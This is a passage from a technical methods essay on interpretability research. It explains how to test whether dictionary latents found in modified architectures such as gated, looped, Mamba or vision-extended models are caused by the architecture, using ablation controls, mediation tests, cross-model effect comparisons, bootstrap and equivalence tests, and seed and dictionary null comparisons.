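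*Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) separates the effect of having a memory pathway from the effect of what the model reads through it by keeping the pathway open and replacing only the retrieved value. A similarly small intervention for expert routing would replace the lowest-scoring expert the router selected with the highest-scoring one it did not, on tokens where their scores were nearly equal. The model would then stay close to a state it could have reached without intervention.

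### Controls for general damage

A control can show how much of a latent's decline comes from general damage. The researcher disables an unmodified component at a similar depth, such as an ordinary feedforward block. Disabling it should raise the loss about as much as disabling the architectural change does. The control has to be in the modified model, because architectures differ in how well they tolerate damage. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), for example, swapping a single layer hurt a fully looped model, which reuses the same layers several times, much more than the other models.

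Matched shared latents provide a second control. Suppose fixing the gate and removing an ordinary block each raise the loss by 0.50 nats, and the following shares of activity survive:

| Latents | Gate fixed | Ordinary block removed |
|---|---|---|
| Modified-only latent | 20% | 85% |
| Matched shared latents | 80% | 82% |

Holding the gate fixed removes 80% of the modified-only latent's activity but only 20% of the shared latents' activity. Removing the ordinary block affects both about equally, so general fragility doesn't explain the difference. If removing the ordinary block also cut the modified-only latent's activity to 20% of its original level, the test would provide little evidence that the latent depends specifically on the gate.

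The researcher can also disable the gate gradually by replacing its normal value $g$ with $(1-s)\,g + s\,\bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ is its mean, and raising $s$ from 0 to 1. If a latent already weakens at $s = 0.1$ while the loss and the matched latents barely change, it probably depends on the gate.

### The mediation test

The upstream test can show whether the component affects the latent, and ablation can show whether the latent affects behaviour. Even if both effects exist, the component could affect behaviour mainly in other ways. A mediation test estimates how much of the component's effect on behaviour passes through the latent.

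Suppose fixing a gate at its mean raises the loss by 0.50 nats. The researcher repeats the run with the gate fixed, but returns the latent to its normal strength at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}^{\text{off}} + \left(f_i(\mathbf{x}^{\text{on}}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}^{\text{off}})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

If the loss now rises by only 0.35 nats, the share of the effect that passes through the latent is

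$$M = \frac{T - T_{\text{held}}}{T} = \frac{0.50 - 0.35}{0.50} = 0.30$$

where $T$ is the total effect and $T_{\text{held}}$ is the effect that remains when the latent keeps its normal strength.

This 30% needs a baseline, because restoring any part of the normal activation may repair some damage. The controls should be latents whose contributions changed by a vector of about the same length when the researcher fixed the gate. If restoring a control reduces the loss by 0.10 nats on average, only 0.05 of the tested latent's 0.15 nats, or 10% of the total effect, is specific to that latent.

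### Assumptions behind the share

The calculation assumes that the latent does not interact with the gate's other effects. The researcher can check this by adding a fourth run, in which the gate works normally but the latent has the strength it would have with the gate fixed. The losses might be:

| | Latent at normal strength | Latent at the strength it has with the gate fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate working | 3.00 | 3.05 |
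| Gate fixed | 3.35 | 3.50 |

The latent accounts for 0.15 nats (30% of the total effect) with the gate fixed, but only 0.05 nats (10%) with the gate working. The two figures would be equal if the gate and the latent did not interact. Since they differ, the researcher should report both. Part of the gap may come from using the loss, so the calculation is worth repeating with logit differences.

The test also assumes that the latent does not affect the component. This assumption can fail in a looped model, where the output of one loop is part of the input to the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that when researchers changed a model's state in the second loop only, later loops recomputed the content from the context and partly restored the original answer. The researcher should therefore hold the latent at its normal strength in every loop, not just one.

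The dictionary must also capture the whole feature, because shrinkage would make $M$ too low.

Even when these assumptions hold, the percentage can mislead if paths have opposite effects. If the path through the latent raises the loss by 0.30 nats and all other paths lower it by 0.20, the total effect is 0.10 nats and the latent's share is 300%. Results should therefore include the effects in nats as well as the share.

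### Mamba's Off-by-One motif

In their comparison of Pythia and Mamba, Wang and colleagues traced a difference between them to a specific architectural component. Each Mamba layer has a local convolution, which combines a token with the few tokens before it, and a recurrent state, which carries information further along the text. They studied how Mamba continues a repeated pattern such as "A B … A", where A and B are random tokens and the model should predict B next.

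They used path patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt but lets the change spread only along chosen paths. All other activations keep their original values. Here, the other prompt had a different token in place of B.

Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. Replacing the state of any other layer lowered it by no more than 2.2. When the input to layer 17's state was replaced one position at a time, replacing it at the token after B lowered the logit of B by 9.1 to 16.8, while replacing it at B itself had almost no effect.

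Finally, Wang and colleagues replaced the convolution's inputs. Changing the input from either A or B lowered the logit by more than 8. The convolution therefore combines A and B at the token after B, and information about B enters the recurrent state one position late. They call this the Off-by-One motif. They saw it again in a task about names but could not explain why it forms, since Mamba could in principle store B immediately.

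Because the replacement values came from real prompts and the convolution kept working, the activations probably stayed closer to normal than they would have with the convolution disabled. But they found the motif by analysing a circuit rather than by tracing a latent. Their dictionaries take the residual stream as input, while the recurrent state is inside the layer, so comparing latents alone could miss this kind of difference. They also found that both models use the same basic algorithm for the task, which transformers carry out with two attention heads, so an architecture-specific mechanism does not always give a model a new ability.

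### Language models with added vision

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied three language models extended with a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors that the model reads alongside the text. They fine-tuned the base model's dictionary on each extended model and selected latents that responded to images and whose directions had changed most. From these, they kept the latents that were more active on a particular task, such as answering questions about where objects are.

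Few of the latents were new. In PaliGemma 2, one of the models, 96.4% kept their original direction, 3.4% changed direction and 0.2% had no match in the base dictionary. Starting from the base dictionary probably favours old latents, so the 0.2% figure may be too low.

Batra and colleagues tested each latent separately by removing its direction $\mathbf{v}$ from every text token at every layer, replacing each output $\mathbf{y}$ with $\mathbf{y} - (\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{v})\mathbf{v}$. This removes more than subtracting the latent's contribution would, because it also removes the direction where the latent is inactive. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

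| Model | Latents removed | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Ten selected latents | −12.3 | −0.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Ten random latents from the same layers | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| LLaVA-MORE | Ten selected latents | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-MORE | Ten latents from a dictionary trained from scratch | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The selected latents clearly affect spatial answers, but the comparison with random latents exaggerates the difference. The ten selected latents were those with the largest effects, and the random ones did not match them in frequency or strength.

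The from-scratch dictionary is also a weak control. Its ten selected latents all came from one early layer and were active on every spatial test example, so the selection method failed to find task-specific latents. The result does not show that such a dictionary contains no useful latents. This matters for comparing architectures because models trained from scratch usually need dictionaries trained from scratch too.

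Batra and colleagues also ran a kind of upstream test, replacing the image with a plain grey one while keeping the text the same. This reduced the average activation of spatial latents by 8.3%, of safety latents by 21.8%, and of latents for reading text in images by 36.8%. These latents respond to images, but most of their activation did not depend on what the image showed. A grey image still passes through the vision encoder, so this tests the effect of the encoder's input, not of the encoder itself.

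They then removed the directions of the ten spatial latents from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which already had the vision encoder but had not yet been instruction-tuned. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the final version. Some of this gap is probably due to choosing the latents by their effects in the final version. The rest must come from the additional training, because both versions have the encoder. The study therefore shows that the latents affect accuracy, but not that the architectural change produced them.

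### A modification that exists only during training

In *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues added gates that keep only the $k$ most relevant neurons or attention units active in each group. They trained the model with and without this restriction at the same time. After training, they removed the gates, leaving a standard transformer, so an upstream test has no component to disable.

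The gates still changed what the model learned. With one version of the gates and $k = 4$, a sparse autoencoder averaged 4.01 active latents, compared with 7.22 for the baseline model. The circuit for a task about names had 30 connections instead of 79. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.73 to 6.58.

Attributing a latent to these gates requires comparing models trained with and without them, using several random seeds for each. Varying the strength of the restriction could help, but here the number of connections showed no steady trend, going from 36 to 30, 54 and 36 as $k$ fell from 8 to 4, 2 and 1.

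As the training method suggests, sometimes disabling a modified model's new component during training could make upstream tests more reliable, because disabling it later would no longer put the model in an unfamiliar state. But training this way might also change which latents the model learns.

### Gated, looped and differential attention

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced a dictionary latent to gated, looped or differential attention. The closest work on gates concerns attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little useful information. In the models trained for *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention sinks disappeared when each head or channel had a gate that responded to the current activation, but remained when the gate was static.

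Comparing models trained with different gates gives stronger evidence than disabling a gate after training, because each model learned with the gate it had. The models with static gates also control for the presence of a gate. A researcher could test a latent found only in the modified model the same way, by training several models with static gates and checking whether the latent still appears.

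*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites work that explains attention sinks as an implicit gate, which a model stops using once it has an explicit one. If that explanation is right, a latent connected to the new gate might perform a function that the standard model performs with attention sinks. The latent could then have no close counterpart in the standard model's dictionary, even though both models perform the same function.

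*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that each loop tends to repeat stages of processing similar to those of an ordinary transformer. Skipping one loop may therefore leave a latent active because another loop computes it again. Skipping more loops is an imperfect solution because a model performs worse when run with a different number of loops than in training (*Solve the Loop*, 2026).

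Differential attention has a more distinctive signature, negative attention scores, which ordinary attention cannot produce. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) found that it gives these scores to a substantial fraction of tokens. A researcher could set only the negative scores to zero and see which latents found only in the modified model stop activating. As a control, the researcher could set an equal amount of positive attention to zero.

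## How should effects be compared with the standard model?

Even if the new architecture produces a latent, the standard model may perform the same function in another way. To find out, the researcher has to choose a counterpart in the standard model, remove it, and compare the effect with that of removing the latent from the modified model. Most of these steps come from published work, but combining them this way is a proposal.

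### Why raw effects are not comparable

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints, or copies of the same model saved at different points in training. In one test on Pythia-1B, they replaced the middle layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. The loss rose by 0.03 in the checkpoint that had trained on 1 billion tokens, by 0.16 at 4 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the smaller increases to the early checkpoints' high original loss, which meant they had less performance to lose. All three checkpoints have the same architecture, so an 18-fold difference in loss increase between two models can occur without any difference in architecture.

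Removing a latent can also raise the loss less in a better model, even if the logits change by the same amount, because that model's predictions are more confident (lower-entropy). Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and removing a latent lowers the correct token's lead by 0.1 logits. If the correct token had a probability of 0.5, the loss rises by 0.051 nats. If it had a probability of 0.9, the loss rises by only 0.010 nats, about a fifth as much.

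Effects measured in logits also depend on the scale of each model's logits. If the correct token leads by 2 logits in one model and by 6 in the other, a latent that supplies a tenth of the lead contributes 0.2 logits in the first and 0.6 in the second.

The length of the activations matters when a researcher adds or removes a vector of fixed length. A vector of length 4 is a small change to an activation of length 100 but a large change to one of length 20. To balance the two models' contributions to training, Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled each model's activations to a median length of $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the models' widths. This is 64 for Llama and Qwen, which are both 4,096 wide. They also excluded from training any activation more than twice as long as the median of its batch. This mattered most for Qwen, where some activations, especially at the first token,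 were up to ten times as long as the median.

The models may also differ in how many layers follow the change. At the halfway point, Pythia-160M has 6 layers left and Mamba-130M has 12. Extra layers can amplify the change or compensate for it, so there is no general correction.

### What to match before testing

The cleanest design trains both models on the same data, with the same tokenizer and for the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba comes close. Both models learned from the same dataset, and they differ by about 30 million parameters because Pythia has separate word vectors for input and output. Every dictionary had 24,576 latents.

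If the models use different tokenizers, the researcher has to decide which activations to compare. One model might treat "1989" as one token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the shorter piece of text until the two pieces matched, then used the activation at the last token of each. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 texts with Llama and Qwen, and most failures involved unusual characters. Average loss per token also can't be compared across different tokenizers, so loss per character is a better measure.

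A modified model and a standard model cannot match on every property at once. Chaudhari and colleagues, for example, matched their models' active parameters but not their total parameters. Researchers can check whether this choice matters by training two standard models, one matched to the modified model on compute and the other on total parameters.

Comparing layers at the same relative depth in the two models is a good starting point. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in one model and picked the layer in the other whose activations correlated best with it, using SVCCA, which compares the main directions of variation.

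The dictionaries also need to match in size. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba latent that was active on timestamps in Wikipedia tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia was active only on the line break after a timestamp. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated features. But their Mamba dictionary had 12,288 latents and their Pythia dictionary had 32,768, and a smaller dictionary also has to combine more features in each latent. They acknowledge this problem but argue that the pattern is too specific to the architecture for dictionary size to explain it, though a single pair of latents can't show which explanation is right.

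Sparsity matters because removing one latent tends to have a larger effect when fewer latents are active, as Cho and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. Even with equal width and sparsity, one model's activations may be harder to reconstruct than the other's. In that case, the researcher can run the comparison twice, once with equal sparsity and once with equal reconstruction quality. Reconstruction quality can be measured by the share of variance explained and by the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, although that increase has the same problem of scale as any other loss change.

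### When the modified model is simply better

Suppose that, after the same number of training tokens, the modified model has a loss of 3.00 and the standard model has a loss of 3.10. Any transformer might learn the modified-only latent once its loss is low enough. To test this, the researcher can compare the standard model with an earlier checkpoint of the modified model whose loss was also 3.10. If the latent already affects that checkpoint's predictions and has no counterpart in the standard model, the lower loss does not explain why only the modified model has it. If the latent has no effect there yet, the researcher can train the standard model further, until its loss reaches 3.00, and look for the latent again.

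Bayazit and colleagues' results show why the stage of training matters. On tasks that require choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject, Pythia-1B's accuracy was stable from 4 billion tokens to the end of training at 286 billion, but the latents it depended on kept changing. For each latent, the researchers added up its effects at three checkpoints and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total.

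| Latent is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| The word "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |

Comparing the last two checkpoints would make the latents for prepositions and "man" look exclusive to the final one, even though both checkpoints come from the same training run. Matching models on benchmark accuracy is therefore not enough. Matching them on loss on ordinary text is stricter, and testing several checkpoints is safer than relying on one.

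A loss-matched checkpoint has seen fewer tokens than the standard model, so this comparison should supplement the token-matched one, not replace it. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model because training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end. A separate, shorter run that ends at the right loss avoids this second difference.

### Choosing a counterpart

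The table lists the four main ways to choose a counterpart, roughly from weakest to strongest. In it, $f(x)$ is the modified-only latent's strength, $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction, $\mathbf{v}$ is the free vector from the section on dictionary artifacts, and $W$ is the matrix of a stitching map.

| Counterpart | How to find it | What to subtract in the standard model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
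| Single latent | Highest correlation with $f(x)$ | That latent's contribution | Misses features that the dictionary splits |
| Group of latents | Small set that best predicts $f(x)$ | The sum of their contributions | May also remove unrelated features |
| Fitted direction | Fit $\mathbf{v}$ to the standard model's activations | $f(x)\,\mathbf{v}$ | Includes correlated features |
| Stitched direction | Translate $\mathbf{d}$ with the map | $f(x)\,W\mathbf{d}$ | Often inaccurate for rare features |

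A low correlation with every latent from the standard model is weak evidence that the standard model lacks the feature. Wang and colleagues found that latents with correlations near 1 were mostly simple, such as those for one word or punctuation mark, while more complex latents mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two complex latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Even between two dictionaries for the same Pythia model, the best correlation for each latent averaged only 0.81. Latents with extremely low correlations were mostly uninterpretable, so many of them may be noise.

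Comparing against a group of latents helps when the standard dictionary splits the feature across several latents. Suppose the modified-only latent is active on 90 tokens, and the standard dictionary has three latents that are each active on a different 30 of them. Each has a correlation of about 0.58 with the modified-only latent, but together they match it perfectly. Removing one of the three would produce about a third of the full effect. To find the group, the researcher can predict $f(x)$ from a few standard latents and check the prediction on new text. The controls for the group should be other groups of the same size.

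The fitted direction avoids the standard model's dictionary altogether, but it can include other features. Suppose that each feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $\mathbf{w}_j$ in the standard model. The fit for feature $i$ gives approximately

$$\mathbf{v} \approx \mathbf{w}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)}{\mathrm{E}[f_i^2]}\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

so $\mathbf{v}$ contains part of every feature that tends to be active at the same time. A perfect stitching map would avoid this, because it would turn $\mathbf{d}_i$ into exactly $\mathbf{w}_i$. But if there are more features than dimensions, a single matrix generally can't translate all of them correctly, and training favours the common ones. For a rare latent, the fitted direction may therefore be the better choice.

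Chen and colleagues trained maps between two models in both directions at once, with a penalty if translating an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original. To translate a steering vector, they applied the map's matrix without its offset and rescaled the result to length 1. They then recalculated the steering strength from the receiving model's own activations. This last step is worth copying because the strength that suits one model may be wrong for the other.

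The translated vectors made Gemma models respond in another language without being instructed to. They worked about as well as the receiving model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, and more common languages tended to do better. In GPT-2, latents that responded to sentence structure transferred more consistently than those that responded to meaning, which tended to transfer either well or badly. Each pair of models came from the same family and used the same tokenizer, so transfer between different architectures may well be worse.

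Correlating the activity of latents does not measure their effects. Chen and colleagues assessed how well a latent had transferred by multiplying its strength at each token by its direct contribution to the logit of the next token, then correlating these products between the two models. A researcher could use the same score to choose between several candidate latents. The score requires a shared tokenizer and does not capture effects that pass through later layers.

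A weak counterpart always makes the modified-only latent look more exclusive than it is. If the counterpart captures only a third of a shared feature, for example, removing it has too small an effect. The researcher should therefore try all four methods on text not used in the final test, then run that test with the counterpart that had the largest excess effect.

### Comparing excess effects

Suppose the researcher removes the modified-only latent from the modified model and its counterpart from the standard model, then measures how much each model's loss increases on the tokens where the modified-only latent is active. Each model has its own matched controls.

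| | Modified model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent or counterpart | 0.060 nats | 0.020 nats |
| Mean of controls | 0.015 nats | 0.012 nats |
| Excess effect | 0.045 nats | 0.008 nats |
| Standard deviation of controls | 0.010 nats | 0.008 nats |
| Standardised excess | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The difference between the excess effects is

$$D = (0.060 - 0.015) - (0.020 - 0.012) = 0.037 \text{ nats}$$

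Comparing the latent's effect on loss with that of its counterpart in the standard model shows how much more the latent matters to the modified model, provided that the counterpart is a close match and a nat of loss means about the same in both models.

The standardised excess depends less on that last condition. It is the excess effect divided by the standard deviation of the controls' effects, which gives $0.045/0.010 = 4.5$ in the modified model and $0.008/0.008 = 1.0$ in the standard model. If every ablation in the standard model had twice the effect, the excess and the standard deviation would both double, and the result would still be 1.0. If the controls' effects were nearly identical, however, even a trivial excess could look enormous, so the researcher should choose the controls by the same rules in both models and also report the values in nats.

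The numbers in the table would also fit a feature that both models use equally. If the standard dictionary split the feature among three latents and the researcher removed only one, the measured effect would fall from 0.060 nats to 0.020. Repeating the test while removing a group of latents together would reveal this.

### When differences and ratios disagree

Instead of subtracting the controls, the researcher could divide by them. The latent has $0.060/0.015 = 4.0$ times the effect of its controls and the counterpart has $0.020/0.012 = 1.7$ times, so both methods suggest that the latent matters more in the modified model. They can also disagree:

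| | Modified model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent or counterpart | 0.060 nats | 0.020 nats |
| Mean of controls | 0.030 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Excess effect | 0.030 nats | 0.015 nats |
| Ratio to controls | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Here the excess effect is larger in the modified model, but the ratio is larger in the standard model. The right measure depends on how the models' general sensitivity to ablation differs. Subtraction is right if the modified model adds a fixed amount to the effect of removing any latent, and the ratio is right if it multiplies every such effect by the same factor.

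Shared latents can help the researcher decide whether to compare effects by ratio or by difference. The researcher can remove each one from both models and plot the two effects against each other. Points along a line through the origin suggest that the effects differ by a constant factor, while points along a line with a slope of 1 that misses the origin suggest that they differ by a constant amount. If the plot is inconclusive and the ratio and difference still lead to different conclusions, the data do not show that the latent matters more in the modified model. Ratios are also unreliable when the controls have almost no effect, because a tiny change in the denominator can then double the result.

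### An interval for the difference

The difference of 0.037 nats comes from a limited sample of text. A bootstrap estimates how much it would vary across samples. If the test used 500 prompts, the researcher draws 500 from them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the four averages and $D$. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

It is important to draw whole prompts, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent. Each draw should also use the same prompts for both models. Some prompts are easy to disturb in any model, and pairing lets this variation partly cancel. Suppose the excess effects have standard errors of 0.008 and 0.006 nats. If they were independent, the standard error of $D$ would be $\sqrt{0.008^2 + 0.006^2} = 0.010$. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, it is

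$$\sqrt{0.008^2 + 0.006^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.008 \times 0.006} = 0.0072$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.023 to 0.051 nats.

The choice of controls also adds some uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.010 nats across controls, the standard error of their mean is 0.0007 nats for 200 controls but 0.0045 for 5, so a researcher with only 5 should resample the controls as well. Neither step accounts for differences between training runs. Measuring those requires models trained with other random seeds.

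### Showing that the standard model has no such effect

In the worked example, the counterpart's excess effect is 0.008 nats with a standard error of 0.006, which gives a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.020. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant, but it also includes values up to almost half of the effect in the modified model. The result therefore does not rule out such an effect in the standard model.

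An equivalence test can support that claim. Before looking at the test data, the researcher fixes a margin below which an effect would be too small to matter, for example 0.010 nats. The test then asks whether the data rule out effects beyond the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.010 and 0.010. Here the interval is

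$$0.008 \pm 1.645 \times 0.006 = -0.002 \text{ to } 0.018$$

so the test fails. If more data left the estimate at 0.008, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.0012 for the test to succeed, which takes about 24 times as many prompts. If the estimate fell to 0.002, about one and a half times as many would be enough.

The margin has to be set relative to the size of effects in the standard model. If the standard model is generally half as sensitive as the modified one, a margin of one-fifth of the effect in the modified model is two-fifths of the effect an equally important feature would have in the standard model. One option is to measure the effects of shared latents on separate text and set the margin at a fixed fraction of their typical excess effect in the standard model.

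A successful equivalence test means little if the method could not have detected an effect. A positive control checks this by putting shared latents through the same procedure. Suppose 40 shared latents have excess effects of about 0.045 nats in the modified model, and the researcher finds their counterparts in the standard model in the same way. If the counterparts average 0.036 nats, an effect of 0.008 is unusually low. If they average only 0.010, the method loses most of the effect even for features that both models have, and a shared feature would be expected to show an effect of about 0.008.

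The positive controls should be as hard to match as the latent under test. Latents for single words are poor controls for a complex latent because they tend to have nearly perfect matches. Choosing shared latents for their high correlation creates the same problem, since it guarantees a good match. It is better to choose them by subject, such as a language or topic that both models clearly handle well, and to pick ones similar to the tested latent in frequency and complexity.

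Jiralerspong and Bricken's transfer of persona vectors from Llama to Qwen is a useful example for steering experiments. None of the vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's Llama directions, so the successful transfer tested more than whether the crosscoder could translate its own latents.

### Relative Indirect Effects

Bayazit and colleagues developed Relative Indirect Effects (RelIE), the main published measure for comparing a latent's causal importance across models. They used it to find when Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about 1 billion parameters learned the latents behind subject-verb agreement. For each pair or trio of checkpoints from the same training run, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer.

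Each test sentence has a correct and a wrong next token, such as "has" and "have". The outcome for checkpoint $c$ on prompt $x$ is

$$m_c(x) = \ln p_c(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \ln p_c(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

and the indirect effect of latent $i$ is the change in this outcome when its strength is set to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i^c = m_c(x \mid f_i = 0) - m_c(x)$$

A positive value means that removing the latent makes the correct answer less likely relative to the wrong one. RelIE is the second checkpoint's share of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

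$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|}$$

Bayazit and colleagues assign a latent to the first checkpoint if the score is below 0.3 and to the second if it is above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means the effect in the second checkpoint is 2.3 times as large as in the first. For three checkpoints, they divide each absolute effect by the sum of all three, which gives the shares in the table above.

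Removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients. This method multiplies the change in a latent's strength by the average slope of the outcome along the way:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx (0 - f_i)\,\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{10} f_i}$$

The number of passes through the model does not depend on the number of latents. Effects are averaged over prompts, and any average below 0.1 is set to zero.

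To validate the measure, they took the ten latents with the largest effects on each of four agreement tasks and removed them one at a time. They then ranked the latents by the ratio of their real effects in the two checkpoints and compared this ranking with the one given by RelIE. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the relative decoder norm. But decoder norms did slightly better for OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, at 0.941 against 0.915.

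This result shows only that integrated gradients approximate ablation well for the most important latents, not that the score correctly identifies which latents are exclusive to a checkpoint. If $r$ is the ratio of the two effects, then $\mathrm{RelIE} = r/(1+r)$, which always rises with $r$, so the rank correlation would be 1 by definition if the effects were exact instead of estimated.

Bayazit and colleagues call their approach architecture-agnostic because it worked in three families of models, but they never compared one family with another. They kept each comparison within a single training run to avoid differences in tokenizer, data and training objective. Comparing architectures would raise several further problems.

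One problem with RelIE is that it uses raw effects. In the worked example, it would be $0.060/(0.060+0.020) = 0.75$, high enough to assign the latent to the modified model. But if the modified model were 2.5 times as sensitive to every ablation, any latent that both models used equally would score 0.71 and also pass the cut-off. Calculating the score from excess effects gives $0.045/(0.045+0.008) = 0.85$ here, but the score becomes meaningless if either excess effect is negative.

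Ignoring the signs of the effects can hide a real difference. A latent that supports the correct answer in one model and opposes it equally strongly in the other scores 0.5, the same as a latent with identical effects in both. Setting small effects to zero can make similar effects look very different. If a latent's effects are 0.11 and 0.09 and the cutoff falls between them, the smaller one becomes zero and the latent scores 0 or 1, even though it matters almost equally in both models.

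The most serious problem is that RelIE can automatically give modified-only latents the maximum score. It removes the same crosscoder latent from both models, with no separate step for choosing a counterpart. If the latent's direction for the standard model has zero length, removing it there changes nothing, so the latent gets the maximum score. This happens even if the zero results from complete shrinkage or latent decoupling. The score can provide evidence of exclusivity for these latents only if the researcher first finds a counterpart without relying on the crosscoder.

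## How many such latents appear when the architecture has not changed?

Comparing two models almost always turns up some latents that seem exclusive to one of them, even if the models have the same architecture. To measure how many, the researcher runs a null comparison, which repeats the whole analysis with the same dictionary size, sparsity and cut-offs on two sides that do not differ in architecture. Any exclusive latents found this way must have a cause other than architecture.

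### Three null comparisons

| Null | What the researcher compares | What can make a latent look exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary null | Two dictionaries with different random seeds, for one standard model | Chance in dictionary training |
| Seed null | Two standard models with different random seeds | Chance in dictionary training and in model training |
| Data null | One standard model with itself, using different text on each side | Differences between the texts |

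The seed null matters most for comparing architectures, because a modified and a standard model usually differ in their random seeds too. The dictionary and data nulls help explain a high count of exclusive latents. If the seed null gives 800 exclusive latents and the dictionary null gives 700, most of the falsely exclusive latents come from the dictionaries, and training more dictionaries will help more than training more models.

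The dictionary null requires separate dictionaries. A crosscoder has one dictionary for both sides, so giving it the same model and text on each side is a nearly trivial test. Both sets of decoder vectors must rebuild identical activations from identical latent strengths, so the best vectors for the two sides are normally the same and no latent looks exclusive to one side. This test is useful for finding errors in the code, but it can't show how much chance affects a real comparison. To assess the effect of chance, the researcher can retrain the crosscoder with another seed and see which modified-only latents recur.

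### From a count to an excess

Suppose comparing a modified model with a standard one gives 910 modified-only latents, and the seed null gives 800. Only the excess of 110 suggests an architectural difference. If chance produces about 800 exclusive latents in both comparisons, a latent picked at random from the 910 has a 12% chance of belonging to the excess, and we can't tell from the counts which latents those are.

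The excess also has to be larger than the variation between seeds. If other pairs of standard models produced between 700 and 900 exclusive latents, 910 would be barely outside the normal range.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for fine-tuning in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They recorded which latents at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B tended to be active together with which latents at a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest connections. They measured the distance between two models as the share of connections found in either model that were not found in both. Fine-tuning on examples moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from its base, but two fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. After a light form of reinforcement learning, the distances from the base were no larger than those between reruns. They interpret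 this as a failure to detect a change, not as proof that there was none.

They also proved a limit on what a few reruns can show. Applied to architectures, it means that if the modified model were just one more run like $k$ standard ones, the chance that it would be further from all of them than any two of them are from each other is at most $1/(k+1)$. This is because each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. With four standard models, the strongest guarantee is therefore $p \leq 0.20$, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 standard models.

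Training several modified models is more efficient. A researcher could use one standard model as a fixed reference and count the exclusive latents between it and each of four other standard models and four modified ones. If the architecture made no difference, the chance that the two groups of counts would not overlap is at most

$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = 0.029$$

This takes nine models instead of 20, which is still realistic only for small ones.

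### Mamba and Pythia against two nulls

The comparison of Pythia and Mamba by Wang and colleagues includes both a dictionary null and a seed null.

| Pythia latents compared with | Average best correlation | Further drop |
|---|---|---|
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| A Pythia model with another random seed | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The correlation with Mamba is 0.26 below a perfect match. Two dictionaries for the same model already differ by 0.19, and comparing two training runs adds 0.05. That leaves 0.02, or 8% of the total, for the architecture. Without these two null comparisons, a researcher might have attributed the whole 0.26 to the architecture.

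The 0.02 difference may be slightly too low. Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many latents to search, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely. A few latents could also have no counterpart at all, since the average would still fall by only 0.02 if 2.5% of latents lost 0.8 each and the others lost nothing.

The researcher can look for such latents by subtracting each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. Wang and colleagues found that this difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents, and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of them. Latents with a difference far below −0.22 are the best candidates for features that Mamba lacks. But some other latents matched Mamba better than the second Pythia model, so part of the spread must be noise. Replacing Mamba with a third Pythia model would show how many latents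 fall that low by chance.

Similar latents do not imply identical mechanisms, as Mamba's Off-by-One motif shows.

### Latents that do not recur

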